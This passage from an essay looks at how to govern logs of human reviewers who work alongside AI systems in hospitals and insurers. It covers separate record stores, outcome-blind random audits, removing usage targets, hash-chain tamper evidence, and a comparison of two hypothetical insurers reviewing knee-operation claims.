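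Delaying access to logs probably doesn't remove the distortion. The Federal Reserve published its transcripts only after five years, and newer committee members still seem to have become more cautious in the interest-rate discussion.

Hospitals can also store clinical notes and AI system records separately. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends putting content that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, and system logs and confidence scores in technical files. His colleague Jim Flynn argues that "excess AI artifacts muddy" the record's narrative. Separation makes medical sense, because a doctor treating the patient next year needs to find the diagnosis without reading through 40 pages of prompts. It might also reduce defensive padding in the note, although nobody appears to have tested that.

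A critic could fairly call it concealment if patients who request their records never learn that the second store exists. In the Washington case, Henry reports, medical associations described scribe recordings as "merely temporary administrative tools", and the patient lost. But the label a hospital gives a store shouldn't settle the matter. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* explains that patients' federal right of access covers any record used to make decisions about them, which may include a scribe's transcript. A hospital could largely answer the criticism by noting in the medical record that an AI record exists, where it is and when the hospital will delete it.

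### Changing what earns praise

Rules about access do little good if the people who can read the log judge it badly. Laboratory studies mostly support judging people on how they decided rather than on how things turned out, but auditors find this difficult once they know the result. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in case descriptions where the patient's injury was either temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one and kept the care the same, the share of ratings that judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

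An insurer could withhold the result of any appeal from auditors until they have assessed whether the reviewer read the relevant notes. This should make reviewers less defensive about reasonable decisions that turn out badly. The insurer still needs the results afterwards to find out whether the procedure works.

Choosing log entries to audit at random makes it harder to prepare a few good ones for inspection. Suppose a reviewer handles 400 claims a week and an auditor reads each entry with a 2% probability. The chance that the auditor reads none of that week's entries is about one in 3,000. The audit will probably miss a single lapse, but it will almost certainly include entries from a reviewer who never opens the notes. At three minutes per entry, it takes an average of 24 minutes a week.

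There is good evidence that a higher chance of an audit changes behaviour. In a 2007 study of village road projects in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, but officials gave more project jobs to their relatives. The study supports frequent checking more than random selection, but it also suggests that audits may shift some misconduct into other forms. In the laboratory, random checks didn't make judgments more accurate.

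Removing usage targets should reduce metric gaming such as tokenmaxxing. Defining a target more strictly often leads to new ways of gaming it. Chappidi and colleagues describe office workers who met attendance rules by "coffee badging", or tapping in with their card and leaving soon after. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours, which meant recording departures too. Without individual targets, managers lose an easy way to notice people who do very little, but they can still use team totals to plan staffing.

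### Making changes visible

A tamper-evident log would expose people who alter records before an audit and restore them afterwards. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that acts as its fingerprint. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes nine seconds to ninety in entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501. They could recalculate entry 501 and everything after it, so the insurer should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator, every night. A rewritten chain will not match the regulator's copy.

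The chain can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it or that the system logged every decision. It doesn't protect entries added since the deployer last sent out a fingerprint. It reveals deletions but doesn't prevent them. It makes honest corrections more awkward, because staff have to add a new entry instead of fixing the old one. A deployer can delete private details on schedule by storing the contents of entries separately and chaining only their fingerprints.

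The mathematics is reliable, but claims about its effect on behaviour are mostly inference. Someone who can't safely change a record later has more reason to make it misleading at the start.

### The same claim under two regimes

Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to review claims for knee operations. Insurer A lets every manager read the log, ranks reviewers by speed, requires a typed reason only for overrides and deletes entries whenever it likes. Insurer B keeps entries for three years in a hash chain and sets no individual targets. Only its auditors can open individual entries, which they sample at random and judge by how the reviewer reached the decision. Insurer B asks for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the AI's recommendation. It doesn't punish reviewers for mistakes they report unless they acted deliberately. The law protects its later analysis but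 not the entries themselves.

The system recommends denial because it finds no evidence of physiotherapy. The reviewer suspects that the evidence is in a scanned letter that the system couldn't read.

| Step | Insurer A | Insurer B | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the letter | Less likely, because it costs time and rank | More likely, because an auditor may check | Inference from economic theory and laboratory studies |
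| Choosing a button | Accepts to avoid typing | Overrides more readily | Evidence that people correct an AI less when it takes extra effort; inference that claims reviewers do the same |
| Reporting the fault | Keeps quiet or phones a colleague | Reports it | Evidence from aviation that exposure and prosecution reduce reporting; inference that insurance is similar |
| Searching for similar errors | Managers may prefer not to know | Managers have less to fear from looking | Inference from the theory of corporate liability |
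| The patient's lawyer asks for records | The entry may be gone | The lawyer gets the entry but not the analysis | The rules themselves |

Nobody has tested either regime as a whole. The least certain assumption under insurer B is that opening the letter leads to a better decision. The log can't show whether the reviewer read the letter, so insurer B would still need independent checks of accuracy.

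Insurer B's regime is also expensive. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on each claim can finish 3,200 in an eight-hour day, while one who spends two minutes can finish 240. To review every claim at the slower pace, the insurer would need about 13 times as many reviewers. It might sensibly approve cheap claims automatically and save its reviewers for the rest. But rules that apply only to human reviewers would also give it a reason to end human review of denials, where the law allowed that, and class them as the system's own decisions.
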